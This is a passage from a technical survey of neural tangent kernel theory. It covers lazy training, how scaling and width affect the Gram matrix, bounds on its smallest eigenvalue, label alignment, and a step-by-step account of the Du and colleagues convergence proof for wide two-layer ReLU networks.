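*Deep learning* (2021), a survey by Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin, bases its analysis of two-layer networks on the same local condition. For a network with one hidden layer, *Implicit Regularization of the Deep Inverse Prior Trained with Inertia* (2025) gives an explicit bound that also falls like 1/√m. This bound grows with the radius of the ball, so it is tightest near initialisation.

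For deeper networks, Liu and colleagues prove that the Hessian norm is of order 1/√m up to logarithmic factors, in a ball of any fixed radius and with high probability over the starting weights. Here m is the width of the narrowest hidden layer, measured in channels for convolutional layers. The theorem covers fully connected, convolutional and residual networks with smooth activations and a linear output layer. The constants can grow exponentially with depth, so the result applies to networks of fixed depth and increasing width.

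### Multiplying the output by a large factor

Chizat and colleagues explain lazy training by the scale of the model, without any appeal to width. Their criterion from the previous section is that the ratio

κ = ‖r(0)‖ · ‖D²f‖ / ‖J‖²

is much less than 1, where D²f stands for the second derivatives of the outputs. A small gradient step then reduces the loss by a much larger fraction than it changes the Jacobian, so training can finish before the Jacobian has changed noticeably.

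If the output starts at zero, multiplying it by α divides κ by α, because the second derivatives grow by a factor of α and ‖J‖² by α². Chizat and colleagues prove that, if the loss is rescaled to match, the parameters move a distance of order 1/α over any fixed training time and the outputs stay within order 1/α of those of the linearised model. When J has full row rank at the start and the loss is strongly convex in the outputs, the bound on the outputs holds for all time.

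The two-parameter model f = 100uv shows this. Started at (1, 0) with label 1, it fits its sample after its parameters move by about 0.01, and G rises only from 10,000 to 10,002. Large starting weights can have the same effect as the factor of 100, because multiplying all the weights by c in a ReLU network with q layers and no bias terms multiplies the output by c^q. Duplicating every hidden unit with the opposite output weight keeps the starting output at zero, as does subtracting the starting output from the model.

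Lazy training doesn't require overparameterisation. A rescaled model with fewer parameters than samples has a nearly constant but singular G. Its training converges to a local minimum, where some error may remain.

Liu and colleagues object that rescaling does not explain the original infinite-width result of Jacot and colleagues. They split κ into the starting error and the ratio ‖D²f‖/‖J‖². Multiplying the output by α is equivalent to keeping the model and dividing the labels by α. When the output starts at zero, this puts the target very close to the starting point and leaves the ratio unchanged. In the networks that Jacot and colleagues studied, the output starts at order 1 and the labels are not shrunk, so the small ratio is what makes κ small.

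The objection is correct about the mechanism, but it doesn't touch the criterion, which covers both cases. Chizat and colleagues also treat wide two-layer networks directly. For an output that is α(m) times a sum over m units, they show that the expected κ at the start is at most of order

1/√m + 1/(m α(m))

With α(m) = 1/√m, both terms are of order 1/√m. The calculation uses the same bound on the second derivatives as the diagonal Hessian argument, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it does not rely on rescaling.

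Rescaling can make a smooth model of any size lazy, and its parameters then barely move in Euclidean distance. Large width, by contrast, makes certain networks nearly linear at their ordinary output scale, and their parameters move a fixed distance through a region where the second derivatives are small.

### Wide networks with a changing Gram matrix

If width alone kept G constant, it would do so in every wide network. Liu and colleagues give two counterexamples, and the simpler one adds a non-linear function φ after the output of a wide network f. The new model φ(f) has gradient φ′(f)∇f, so its Gram matrix has entries

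φ′(fᵢ) φ′(fⱼ) Gᵢⱼ

where fᵢ is the output of the inner network on sample i. Training must change the outputs by order 1, so the factors φ′ change by order 1 too, even if G itself is constant. Take φ(z) = z + z³/3, an inner output that starts at 0 and a label of 4/3. The inner output must reach 1, which raises φ′ = 1 + z² from 1 to 2. The diagonal entry of the Gram matrix for that sample quadruples, at any width.

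The argument from width fails for the Hessian of φ(f), which contains the term φ″(f)∇f∇fᵀ. The norm of this term, |φ″(f)|·‖∇f‖², is of order 1 because it involves the Euclidean norm of the gradient and not the maximum norm.

Gradient descent still trains such a network. Liu and colleagues consider a wide enough network trained with a small step size η, where |φ′| is at least some ρ > 0 everywhere. They prove that the square loss after t steps is at most (1 − ημρ²)^t times its starting value, for some constant μ > 0. The theorem covers the example, where φ′ ≥ 1. The network's Gram matrix quadruples during training but stays positive definite, which is enough for convergence.

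The experiments used 60 one-dimensional points in three classes and networks with one hidden layer, at widths from 30 to one million. With a linear output, the relative change in the Gram matrix shrank towards zero as the width increased. With a softmax output, the change stayed large. Both measurements used the same weights at every step of the same training runs, so parameter movement cannot explain the difference.

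The softmax example depends on where the model ends and the loss begins. Classifiers usually apply cross-entropy to softmax probabilities, and one can count the softmax as part of the loss. The model's outputs are then the numbers that enter the softmax, and its last layer is linear. Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026), in *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification*, take this view and prove that a wide network stays close to its linearisation throughout training under either of two conditions:

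- The loss includes a penalty on the squared distance from the starting parameters.
- Every class has a positive target probability, as with label smoothing, which replaces a target of 1 by something slightly lower.

The gap is then of order 1/√m up to logarithmic factors. Without the penalty, the result holds only after subtracting the average output or fixing one class as a reference, because adding the same number to every output leaves the softmax unchanged. However, the penalty generally stops training before the fit is perfect.

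Yu and colleagues proved that, with hard labels and no penalty, the outputs grow without bound and the kernel eventually moves away from its limiting value. Separately, a non-linear output changes the Gram matrix even when training stops at a finite solution.

The other counterexample is a bottleneck, a narrow layer between wide ones. Liu and colleagues analyse a network with three hidden layers, the middle one a single unit wide. Everything after that unit is a function of one number b, which is the output of a wide network with a linear last layer. The layers after the bottleneck therefore act like a non-linear output applied to b. With the quadratic activation z²/2 in the wide layers, the final output is ½Ab², where A is a random number of order 1 at initialisation. The second derivative of the output with respect to b is A, and widening the layers on either side of the bottleneck does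 not reduce it.

They prove that the Hessian norm then stays above a positive constant as the wide layers grow, with probability as close to 1 as desired if the constant is small enough. In experiments with wide layers of 10,000 units, they varied the bottleneck from 3 to 1,000 units. The change in the Gram matrix fell roughly as the inverse square root of the bottleneck's width, as the theorem about the narrowest layer predicts.

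### Scaling by 1/m instead of 1/√m

A wide network can also stop being nearly linear with no change to its architecture. Replacing the factor 1/√m with 1/m in the two-layer network above makes the output an average over the units, which is called mean-field scaling. Every first and second derivative shrinks by a further factor of √m. This makes the Hessian norm even smaller, but the gradient is smaller too, so the weights must move further to correct the same error.

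| Order of magnitude, for an error of order 1 | Factor 1/√m | Factor 1/m |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 1 | 1/√m |
| Hessian norm | 1/√m | 1/m |
| Distance moved by the weight vector | 1 | √m |
| Movement of each weight | 1/√m | 1 |
| Relative change in J | 1/√m | 1 |

With the factor 1/m, G is of order 1/m, so training with an ordinary step size would take about m times as long. Multiplying the step size by m compensates for this. Under gradient flow, the step size affects only the speed of training, so the path and the total change in G are the same with or without the correction.

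If a network averages m copies of awx that all start at a = w = 1, the copies stay identical during training, so their average is still awx. Training on x = 1 with label 4 brings every copy to a = w = 2, and the rescaled matrix mG rises from 2 to 8 for every m.

Chizat and colleagues identify 1/m as the critical scaling, because the term 1/(m α(m)) in their bound then no longer shrinks as m grows. At this scaling, the network approaches a mean-field limit, in which a partial differential equation describes how the distribution of the units' weights evolves. Training may also select a different solution in this limit than it does for the linearised network. According to *Deep learning*, the linearised network fits the data while minimising a Euclidean type of norm. For certain two-layer networks with logistic loss in the mean-field limit, gradient flow instead minimises a total-variation norm,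 assuming it converges. This norm favours functions that depend mainly on a few directions of the input.

Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, extend the comparison to deep networks. They describe a scaling by the powers of the width that set each layer's multiplier, the size of its initial weights and the learning rate. The scaling of Jacot and colleagues, mean-field scaling and the default scaling in common software are all special cases. The software default needs a learning rate of order 1/m to remain stable in very wide networks, and with that rate it also gives a fixed kernel.

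Yang and Hu prove that, for any stable scaling in this family that changes the output during training, the infinite-width limit either changes the last hidden layer's representation of the data or follows gradient descent with a fixed kernel, but not both. If the representation changes, the initial output must also be zero in the limit, because the output weights have to be small. The theorem applies to training times that do not grow with the width.

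The maximal-update scaling is meant to produce feature learning. The hidden layers keep their usual starting size, with variance 1/m, but the output weights start smaller by a factor of √m. The learning rate is m times the base rate for the first layer, equal to it for the middle layers and 1/m of it for the last. Each layer then changes as much as it can without the outputs growing without bound as the width increases. In a network with one hidden layer, this is equivalent to mean-field scaling. *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (2023) describes it as the only stable scaling in the family under which every layer learns features in this sense.

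Whether G moves therefore depends on scaling as well as width. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) attributes the behaviour at infinite width to the relationship between the width, the size of the starting weights and the learning rate. Two networks with the same units and training data can end up in opposite regimes if one divides its output by √m and the other by m.

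## The smallest eigenvalue: when it is positive and what it predicts

A nearly constant Gram matrix guarantees convergence only if it starts out positive definite. For a wide network, this depends on whether λ0, the smallest eigenvalue of the limiting Gram matrix, is positive. λ0 depends on the training inputs and the distribution of the starting weights, but not on the labels.

### The limiting matrix of a two-layer ReLU network

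Du and colleagues study the network

f(x) = (1/√m) Σ aᵣ σ(wᵣ · x)

where σ is the ReLU and every input has length 1. The output weights aᵣ are random signs that stay fixed. Training changes only the hidden weight vectors wᵣ, which start as independent standard Gaussian vectors.

The gradient of the output with respect to wᵣ is aᵣx/√m if unit r is on for input x, and zero if it is off. Since aᵣ² = 1, the entry of G for inputs i and j is their inner product times the fraction of hidden units that are on for both. As the width grows, this fraction approaches the probability that a unit with a random weight vector is on for both inputs.

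A unit is on for x when its weight vector lies in the half-space facing x. For two inputs at angle θ, the half-spaces overlap in a wedge of angle π − θ, out of a full turn of 2π. The inner product of the inputs is cos θ, so the limiting Gram matrix G∞ has entries

G∞ᵢⱼ = cos θᵢⱼ (π − θᵢⱼ) / (2π)

On the diagonal the angle is zero and the entry is 1/2. The eigenvalues therefore average 1/2, and λ0 can never exceed that.

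With two inputs, the eigenvectors are again (1, 1) and (1, −1). For angles up to 90 degrees, the second has the smaller eigenvalue, which is 1/2 minus the off-diagonal entry.

| Angle | Off-diagonal entry | λ0 | Largest eigenvalue | Time for the slowest component to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| 60° | 0.167 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 2.1 |
| 10° | 0.465 | 0.035 | 0.965 | 20 |
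| 1° | 0.497 | 0.003 | 0.997 | 243 |

At small angles, λ0 is about θ/(2π), with θ in radians. The network can distinguish two close inputs mainly through the units that are on for one and off for the other. These make up a fraction θ/π of all units, or one in 180 at an angle of 1 degree.

### Why it is enough that no two inputs are parallel

Du and colleagues prove that λ0 is positive if no two training inputs are parallel, however many inputs there are. They treat each input as a function of the weight vector,

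φᵢ(w) = xᵢ if w · xᵢ ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise

and G∞ contains the average inner products of these functions over random w. It is singular only if some combination α₁φ₁ + … + αₙφₙ, with coefficients that are not all zero, vanishes for almost every w.

The function φᵢ jumps by xᵢ where w crosses the hyperplane perpendicular to xᵢ. If no two inputs are parallel, the hyperplanes are all different, so hyperplane i contains a point that lies on none of the others. Near that point, every function except φᵢ is constant. Crossing hyperplane i there changes the combination by αᵢxᵢ, but the combination is zero on both sides, so αᵢ is zero. The same argument applies to every i.

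"Parallel" here includes inputs that point in opposite directions. If the data consist of just one opposite pair, no unit is on for both inputs, so the off-diagonal entry is zero and λ0 is 1/2. But six inputs spaced 60 degrees apart around a circle form three opposite pairs, and the formula then gives λ0 = 0, with eigenvector (1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1).

The cause is that f(x) − f(−x) is a linear function of x for any weights, because σ(z) − σ(−z) = z. Labels that alternate between 1 and −1 around the circle would require this difference to equal 2 at three inputs that sum to zero, but a linear function's values at those inputs must also sum to zero. A network of this form without bias terms therefore cannot fit those labels at any width.

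### Near-duplicates and growing datasets

The proof shows that λ0 is positive but not how large it is. A single pair of close samples can make it small. λ0 is the minimum of vᵀG∞v over all vectors v of length 1, and v can have entries 1/√2 and −1/√2 for the two samples in the pair and zeros elsewhere. If two samples lie 1 degree apart, λ0 is at most 0.003, no matter how well separated the others are.

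*Bounds for the smallest eigenvalue of the NTK for arbitrary spherical data* (Karhadkar, Murray and Montúfar, 2024) bounds this eigenvalue from above and below for wide two-layer ReLU networks in which both layers train. Let δ be the distance between the closest two inputs, counting an input and its opposite as the same point. In a fixed dimension, and up to constants and logarithms, the smallest eigenvalue is at least δ². It is also at most of the order of the ordinary distance between the closest two inputs. In the two-input example, λ0 is proportional to the angle, so it scales like the upper bound.

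More data brings the closest inputs nearer to each other. Among n random points on the unit sphere in d dimensions, the smallest distance is about n^(−2/(d−1)). For 10,000 points in three dimensions, this distance is 0.0001, which puts the smallest eigenvalue roughly between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁴. In 101 dimensions it is 0.83, so the number of samples hardly matters. Karhadkar and colleagues show that for such data the eigenvalue stays at order 1, up to logarithmic factors, only if the dimension grows at least as fast as log n.

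Real images have many pixels, but they are far from uniformly random, and large collections contain many similar ones. *On Learning Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (2019) proves that the smallest eigenvalue tends to zero as the number of training examples, n, grows, and the convergence rate that Du and colleagues guarantee tends to zero with it.

### Values for tanh, and a start at which λ0 is zero

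Zhu estimated λ0 numerically for two-layer tanh networks in which both layers train and the biases stay at zero. The starting weights were Gaussian and the inputs were random points on the unit sphere.

| Inputs | Dimension | λ0 over ten random sets of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8 | 0.048 to 0.066 |
| 32 | 16 | 0.054 to 0.086 |

The average eigenvalue in this setting is about 0.86, so the smallest is only 6–10% of that, even for a few well-spread inputs. The larger set does not have a smaller λ0, but its dimension is also twice as high.

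Zhu's machine-checked convergence theorem assumes λ0 > 0, and the paper includes an example that violates this assumption, in which all hidden weights and biases start at zero. Since tanh(0) = 0 and its derivative there is 1, the limiting matrix has entries xᵢ · xⱼ. Its rank is at most the input dimension d, so it is singular when the number of inputs n exceeds d. With 16 inputs in 8 dimensions, at least half of the eigenvalues are zero. Near this initialisation, the network's output is to first order a linear function of the input, and adding hidden units does not change that. λ0 therefore depends on the initial weights as well as the data.

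### Why λ0 underestimates the speed of training

Real residuals rarely lie entirely along the slowest eigenvector, which is the worst case that a guarantee based on λ0 has to allow for. Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, replaced the worst case with a formula for the whole training curve. They used the same ReLU network but with small starting weights, so that its outputs start near zero and the residual starts near −y. If the network is wide enough and the step size η small enough, then with high probability the residual after k steps satisfies

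‖r(k)‖² ≈ Σ (1 − ηλᵢ)^(2k) (vᵢ · y)²

where λᵢ and vᵢ are the eigenvalues and unit-length eigenvectors of G∞. The projections vᵢ · y decide how much of the error decays at each rate.

For the two inputs 10 degrees apart, equal labels (1, 1) lie along the fast eigenvector and the error halves in 0.7 units of time, while opposite labels (1, −1) lie along the slow eigenvector and the error takes 20 units to halve. With labels (1, 0.9), the component along the slow eigenvector accounts for only 0.3% of the squared error, so training is almost as fast as with equal labels.

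This explains why networks take longer to fit random labels. If a fair coin toss sets each label to 1 or −1, the expected square of vᵢ · y is exactly 1 for every eigenvector, so the error is spread evenly over all of them, including the many with small eigenvalues.

Arora and colleagues tested the explanation on two classes of MNIST and two of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, with 10,000 training images from each dataset. They trained a network with 10,000 hidden units by gradient descent, using all the training images at each step. The eigenvalues of G∞ fell off quickly. The true labels projected mostly onto the top eigenvectors, whereas random labels projected almost uniformly across all of them. Training was fastest with the true labels, slower with random ones, and slowest when the label vector was the eigenvector for λ0, the case the worst-case guarantee describes.

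The same projections determine how far the weights travel. In a wide network with small starting weights, the total distance is approximately the square root of

yᵀ(G∞)⁻¹y = Σ (vᵢ · y)² / λᵢ

For the inputs 10 degrees apart, the distance is 1.4 with equal labels and 7.6 with opposite ones. Arora and colleagues use the limit on distance to bound the error on new data by √(2yᵀ(G∞)⁻¹y/n), plus a smaller term. When they replaced a growing share of the labels with random ones, this quantity rose in step with the measured test error.

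### Label alignment

Arora and colleagues compared the top eigenvectors with the rest but did not measure how the projections fall off. Marreddy and Liu (2026), in *Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime*, report a power law for each of two vectors:

- For the labels, (vᵢ · y)² is proportional to λᵢ².
- For the starting residual, (vᵢ · r(0))² is proportional to λᵢ.

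They found both patterns outside the top few eigenvalues, in a fully connected network with five hidden layers of width 512 and in a convolutional network. The data came from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of Tiny ImageNet. Because very small eigenvalues are hard to compute accurately, they used batches of 100 images and averaged the results. The patterns persisted during training.

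Their explanation for the exponent 2 starts from two inputs at a small angle θ. The smaller eigenvalue is proportional to θ, as in the two-layer formula above. Its eigenvector is (1, −1)/√2, so the squared projection of the labels onto it is (y₁ − y₂)²/2. If the difference between labels is at most a constant times the distance between inputs, this squared projection is at most of order θ², the same order as the square of the eigenvalue.

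The argument gives only an upper bound. Two near-identical images of the same class have the same label, so the projection of their labels is exactly zero. For larger datasets, the corresponding theorem covers at least one small eigenvalue for a close pair, but not the whole spectrum. The power law is therefore an empirical finding.

As λᵢ becomes small, λᵢ² falls much faster than λᵢ, so the labels can account for only a small part of the residual along the slow eigenvectors. If both fits are right, the rest must come from the network's random output before training, and starting with zero output would remove most of the error that is slowest to shrink. Marreddy and Liu do not draw this conclusion from the difference between the two exponents.

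Marreddy and Liu turn the residual pattern into a bound. They assume that (vᵢ · r(0))² lies between (c − δ)λᵢ and (c + δ)λᵢ for every i, with δ much smaller than c. For a smooth and sufficiently wide network with a small enough step size, the loss after t steps is then, up to an arbitrarily small error, between (c − δ)/2 and (c + δ)/2 times

Σ λᵢ (1 − ηλᵢ)^(2t)

The terms with large eigenvalues dominate this sum at the start and shrink fastest. For the two inputs 10 degrees apart, with a residual that follows the pattern exactly, gradient flow leaves 5% of the loss after 2 units of time, while the bound based on λ0 alone allows up to 87%.

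To check the bound, they trained both kinds of network on subsets of 1,000 images for 200 steps with η = 0.01, and computed the predicted curves from the Gram matrix at initialisation. The curve based on the smallest eigenvalue stayed nearly flat while the actual loss fell quickly. The new curve followed the actual loss closely, though the comparison is graphical, with no numerical measure of fit. The experiment also tests only early training, since a component with eigenvalue 0.01 loses about 4% of its squared error in 200 steps. The close match shows that little of the error lay along such components, but it does not show how training eventually removes that error.

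The experiments also do not meet the theorem's assumptions, because the networks used ReLU, which is not smooth, and the top few eigenvalues did not follow the pattern that the theorem requires of all of them. The smallest eigenvalue, λ0, no longer sets the rate, but the width the theorem requires still depends on it. With five hidden layers and everything else fixed, that width grows as the 34th power of 1/λ0.

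## The two-layer theorem of Du and colleagues, step by step

If λ0 is positive, the Gram matrix of a wide enough network is positive definite when training starts. Du and colleagues proved that it then stays positive definite and that gradient descent brings the training error to zero. Their proof bounds the number of times units switch on or off, because the Jacobian of a ReLU network jumps at each switch. These jumps rule out the argument for smooth models, which needs a bound on how fast the Jacobian changes.

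### The two theorems

The theorem covers the two-layer ReLU network from the previous section, f(x) = (1/√m) Σ aᵣσ(wᵣ · x), with fixed random signs aᵣ, Gaussian initial weights wᵣ and inputs of norm 1. The network is trained with the square loss, and the labels are bounded in absolute value by a fixed constant.

Let δ be the probability with which the guarantee may fail, and suppose λ0 > 0. If the width m is at least a constant times n⁶/(λ0⁴δ³), then with probability at least 1 − δ over the random start, gradient flow satisfies

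‖r(t)‖² ≤ exp(−λ0t) ‖r(0)‖² for all t ≥ 0

For gradient descent the width condition is the same, and the step size η may be at most of order λ0/n². After k steps,

‖r(k)‖² ≤ (1 − ηλ0/2)^k ‖r(0)‖²

This is linear convergence, so the number of steps needed to bring the squared error below ε grows only as log(1/ε). Once the network is wide enough, adding more units does not improve the guaranteed rate. The theorems bound only the training error, not the error on new inputs.

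The proof relies on the fact that, with ReLU, the weights affect G only through the activation pattern, meaning which hidden units are on for which inputs. Each entry of G is the inner product of two inputs times the fraction of hidden units that are on for both, so G stays exactly constant as the weights move, as long as no unit switches on or off for any input.

### The matrix at the start

Each entry of G(0) is an inner product times an average over m independent units. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such an average strays from its expected value. Applied to all n² entries together, it gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

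|Gᵢⱼ(0) − G∞ᵢⱼ| ≤ 4 √(log(n/δ)/m)

The norm of an n-by-n matrix is at most n times its largest entry. The distance ‖G(0) − G∞‖ is therefore at most λ0/4 once

m ≥ 256 n² log(n/δ) / λ0²

The smallest eigenvalue of G(0) is then at least 3λ0/4. With 100 samples, λ0 = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, this bound requires 1.8 billion hidden units, which is the smaller of the proof's two width requirements.

### Small movements flip few patterns

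Suppose that no hidden weight vector w moves farther than a distance R from its start. Since every input x has length 1, the value w · x, which decides whether the unit is on for x, changes by at most R. The unit can switch for x only if this value started within R of zero. The starting value has a standard normal distribution, whose density is never above 0.4, so the probability that it lies in that range is at most 0.8R. With R = 0.01, we expect fewer than 1 in 100 of these on/off states to switch.

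An entry Gᵢⱼ changes only through units that switch for xᵢ or for xⱼ, so its expected change is at most 1.6R. The norm of G − G(0) is at most the sum of the changes in all n² entries, which has an expected value of at most 1.6n²R. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative random quantity exceeds its mean by a factor of 1/δ with probability at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, therefore,

‖G − G(0)‖ ≤ 1.6 n²R / δ

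This is at most λ0/4 if R is about 0.16 δλ0/n². The smallest eigenvalue of G then stays at or above 3λ0/4 − λ0/4 = λ0/2.

The weights during training depend on the starting weights, so they are not a fresh random sample. Du and colleagues avoid this problem by counting every unit that could switch under some movement of size R. This count depends only on the starting weights, so the bound holds simultaneously for all weight settings within R of the start, including those reached during training.

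### A decaying error limits the movement

Suppose that the smallest eigenvalue of G has stayed at or above λ0/2 up to time t. Then the residual equation implies that the squared error ‖r‖² has decayed at least as fast as exp(−λ0t).

The error also sets the speed of each unit. Sample i pulls on a weight vector with a force of at most |rᵢ|/√m, because the output weights are ±1 and the inputs have length 1. The n pulls add up to at most √(n/m) ‖r‖. The norm ‖r‖ decays at least as fast as exp(−λ0t/2), and the integral of this exponential over all time is 2/λ0. No unit can therefore have moved farther than

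R′ = 2√n ‖r(0)‖ / (√m λ0)

The printed lemma omits the factor 2 that comes from integrating the decay of the norm. This changes only the constant in the required width.

### Why neither condition can fail first

These two steps are circular, because G stays well conditioned if the units stay close to their starting points, which they do if G stays well conditioned. The proof resolves this by considering the first time at which either condition could fail.

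Assume that R′ is smaller than R, and suppose some unit eventually reaches distance R from its start. Because the weights move continuously, there is a first time t₀ at which this happens. Up to t₀ every unit has been within R, so the smallest eigenvalue of G has been at least λ0/2. This bound implies that no unit has moved farther than R′ by time t₀, which contradicts a unit being at distance R. So no unit ever reaches distance R, and the eigenvalue bound and the decay of the error hold for all time.

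The local argument for smooth models works in the same way, but it confines the whole parameter vector to a ball. Here each unit may move at most R, so the whole vector may move up to √m R. Width helps because R does not depend on m, while R′ shrinks like 1/√m. The fraction of patterns that can flip is at most of order R′, so the change in G also shrinks like 1/√m.

### Where the sixth power of n comes from

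Solving R′ < R for the width gives

m > 163 n⁵ ‖r(0)‖² / (δ²λ0⁴)

The sixth factor of n comes from the starting error. At random initialisation, the output on each input has mean zero and mean square 1/2. If the labels are bounded, the expected value of ‖r(0)‖² is therefore of order n. By Markov's inequality, ‖r(0)‖² is at most of order n/δ with probability at least 1 − δ, so the required width is of order n⁶/(λ0⁴δ³).

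The bound requires √m to grow at least in proportion to n³. Summing the changes in all n² entries of G gives a factor of n², the combined gradient from n samples on one unit gives √n, and the initial error gives another √n. The fourth power of λ0 arises in the same way, because λ0 determines both how far the units may move and how quickly the error shrinks.

With 100 samples, labels ±1, λ0 = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, the condition requires about 2 × 10²⁰ hidden units. With similar values and a smooth activation, the local condition required 16 million.

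Much of this width comes from the method of proof. Take two perpendicular inputs with labels ±1, for which λ0 is 1/2. With δ = 0.1 and a starting error of average size, the formula requires 25 million units. G is diagonal here, and each diagonal entry is the fraction of units that are on for one input. An entry falls from 1/2 to 1/4 only if half of the units that started on for that input switch off. This cannot happen until some units have moved by about 0.67, and R′ is below 0.67 once the network has about 200 units.

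Du and colleagues write that they used only the simplest probability inequalities to keep the proof clean, and they expected sharper ones to reduce the required width. Later papers did reduce it.

### What discrete steps add

With steps of finite size, a unit can switch mid-step, and the change in the outputs is then no longer exactly −ηGr. For each input, Du and colleagues divide the units into safe ones, which cannot switch within distance R of their start, and unsafe ones, which might. The outputs of the safe units change linearly over the step, so their contribution is −ηGr with the unsafe units left out of G. For the unsafe units, the proof uses only the fact that a ReLU output never changes by more than its input does.

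There are few unsafe units, at most a constant times mnR/δ over all n inputs. Putting the pieces together gives

‖r(k+1)‖² ≤ (1 − ηλ0 + Cηn²R/δ + η²n²) ‖r(k)‖²

for some constant C. The term with R is the cost of possible switches, and the choice of R as a small multiple of δλ0/n² keeps it well below ηλ0. The term η²n² is the cost of overshooting. It is small compared with ηλ0 only if η is below a small multiple of λ0/n², which is where the limit on the step size comes from. Half of the decrease ηλ0 is left over, and this gives the factor 1 − ηλ0/2 in the theorem.

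Induction over the steps replaces the argument about a first moment of failure. If the error has shrunk at the claimed rate up to step k, the movements form a geometric series with a sum of at most 4√n ‖r(0)‖/(√m λ0), twice the bound for gradient flow. If this bound is below R, the error also shrinks at the claimed rate in the next step.

The theorem's limit on η is stricter than stability requires. If G stayed equal to G∞, training would be stable for any η below 2/λmax. The eigenvalues of G∞ add up to n/2, so this limit is at least 4/n, whereas the theorem's step size is of order λ0/n². The theorem's limit is smaller because the proof bounds the overshoot using n, the largest possible size of G.

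### Training both layers, and adding biases

Du and colleagues also extend the gradient-flow theorem to networks whose output weights train. The Gram matrix is then the sum of one part from the hidden weights and one from the output weights. The output part has no negative eigenvalues, so it can only speed up the decay. Each unit's contribution to the hidden part is now multiplied by the square of its output weight, so the proof must also keep every output weight within λ0/(16n²) of its starting value of ±1. A few of the m units respond unusually strongly to some input, which makes their output weights move faster, and allowing for them adds a logarithmic factor to the required width.

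Jentzen and Kröger (2026), in *Convergence rates for gradient descent*, bring the setting closer to practice. Their network has biases and can have several outputs, and its activation can be any continuous piecewise linear function with finitely many pieces, except a single straight line. The weights start with the variances commonly used for ReLU networks, and the biases start at zero. The output weights again stay fixed. If the smallest eigenvalue λ of their limiting matrix is at most 1, the required width for n samples is of order n⁷/(δ⁴λ⁵). The step size may then be of order δ²λ/n for the mean squared error, which corresponds to δ²λ/n² for the summed loss used here.

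They state the theorem for any distinct inputs, whereas Du and colleagues require that no two inputs be parallel. For ReLU units with biases that start at zero, having distinct inputs does not seem to be enough. On the one-dimensional inputs 1, 2 and 3, every unit starts either on for all three or off for all three. The entries of the 3 × 3 limiting matrix are then proportional to 1 + xᵢxⱼ, so its rank is 2 and its smallest eigenvalue is zero.

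### The earlier result of Li and Liang

The idea of tracking activation patterns came from Li and Liang's *Learning Overparameterized Neural Networks via Stochastic Gradient Descent on Structured Data* (2018). They observed that the wider a network is, the less likely a given unit is to switch for a given input within a fixed number of steps. They studied classification with cross-entropy loss, on data in which every class consists of several small clusters and clusters from different classes are well separated.

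Their proof compares the true gradient with a "pseudo gradient", which they compute as if every unit kept its starting pattern. They show that the pseudo gradient is large unless the error is small, and that the two gradients agree for most units early in training. The argument works only if this early period lasts long enough.

In their simplified case, each cluster is a single point and every step uses all the data. While the error is above ε, each step with learning rate η lowers the loss by about ηmε², so training takes about 1/(ηmε²) steps. The gradients agree on all but a small fraction of units for about ε/(η√m) steps. If we ignore logarithms and treat the properties of the data as constants, the agreement lasts long enough for training to finish once m is of order 1/ε⁶. On this estimate, reducing the error tenfold requires a network a million times as wide, and no finite width guarantees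 zero error.

Du and colleagues removed the required width's dependence on the target accuracy ε. Their Gram matrix bound makes the error decay exponentially, so the total movement of each unit stays finite however long training runs. The change from cross-entropy to the square loss also matters, because only the square loss has a minimum at finite outputs.

Du and colleagues also point out that their step size does not depend on the width, while Li and Liang need a learning rate proportional to 1/m. This difference is mostly a matter of convention. Li and Liang leave out the factor 1/√m and instead initialise the hidden weights with variance 1/m. Rewriting their network with the factor and unit-variance weights multiplies the effective learning rate by m, which cancels the 1/m.

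The older theorem is stronger in another respect. It covers stochastic gradient descent, which uses a small batch of examples at each step, and it bounds the probability of misclassifying a new input. The required width and number of examples depend on the number of clusters and the distance between them, but not on the input dimension.

### The experiment

Du and colleagues tested the proof's predictions on synthetic data. They drew 1,000 inputs uniformly from the unit sphere in 1,000 dimensions and gave each a label from a standard normal distribution, unrelated to the input. They trained networks of several widths for 100 epochs of gradient descent with a fixed step size. For each width they recorded the training error, the fraction of the mn activation patterns that had changed since initialisation, and the largest distance any unit had moved.

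As the theory predicts, in wider networks the error fell faster, fewer patterns flipped and the largest movement was smaller.

The experiment supports the mechanism, but it cannot test the theorem's conditions. Random inputs in 1,000 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, which makes λ0 about 1/4, within a factor of two of its largest possible value, 1/2. Even in this favourable case, n⁶/λ0⁴ is more than 10²⁰, far beyond the width of any network anyone could train. The steps must also have been much larger than the theorem allows. At a step size of λ0/n², 100 steps add up to 0.000025 units of training time, but even the fastest-shrinking component of the error takes about half a unit to halve.

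Du and colleagues suggest that wider networks train faster because G is more stable and so keeps a larger smallest eigenvalue. But a wider network also starts with a G closer to its limit, so G's smallest eigenvalue may already be larger before training begins, which could also explain the faster training. Du and colleagues did not report the eigenvalues of G. Measuring them at the start and again during training would separate the two effects.

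### The machine-checked theorem

Zhu gives a convergence theorem for two-layer networks whose whole proof Lean has checked. It follows the same plan as the proof above but requires a smooth activation, so it is a relative of the ReLU theorem and not a verification of it. Its assumptions are:

- The activation function and its derivative are bounded, and the derivative is Lipschitz. Lean has confirmed these properties for tanh.
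- Both layers train, while the biases stay fixed.
- Every hidden unit has a twin with the same starting weights and the opposite output weight, +1 or −1. The starting output is therefore zero, and r(0) = −y.
- λ0 is positive. Lean has not proved this for any particular distribution of starting weights.
- The width satisfies explicit inequalities, with no hidden constants.

The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, gradient flow exists, is unique and satisfies

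‖r(t)‖² ≤ exp(−λ0t/2) ‖y‖²

The guaranteed rate is half the rate for ReLU because the proof uses a weaker lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of G. It guarantees only that this eigenvalue is at least λ0/2 at the start of training and stays at least λ0/4 throughout.

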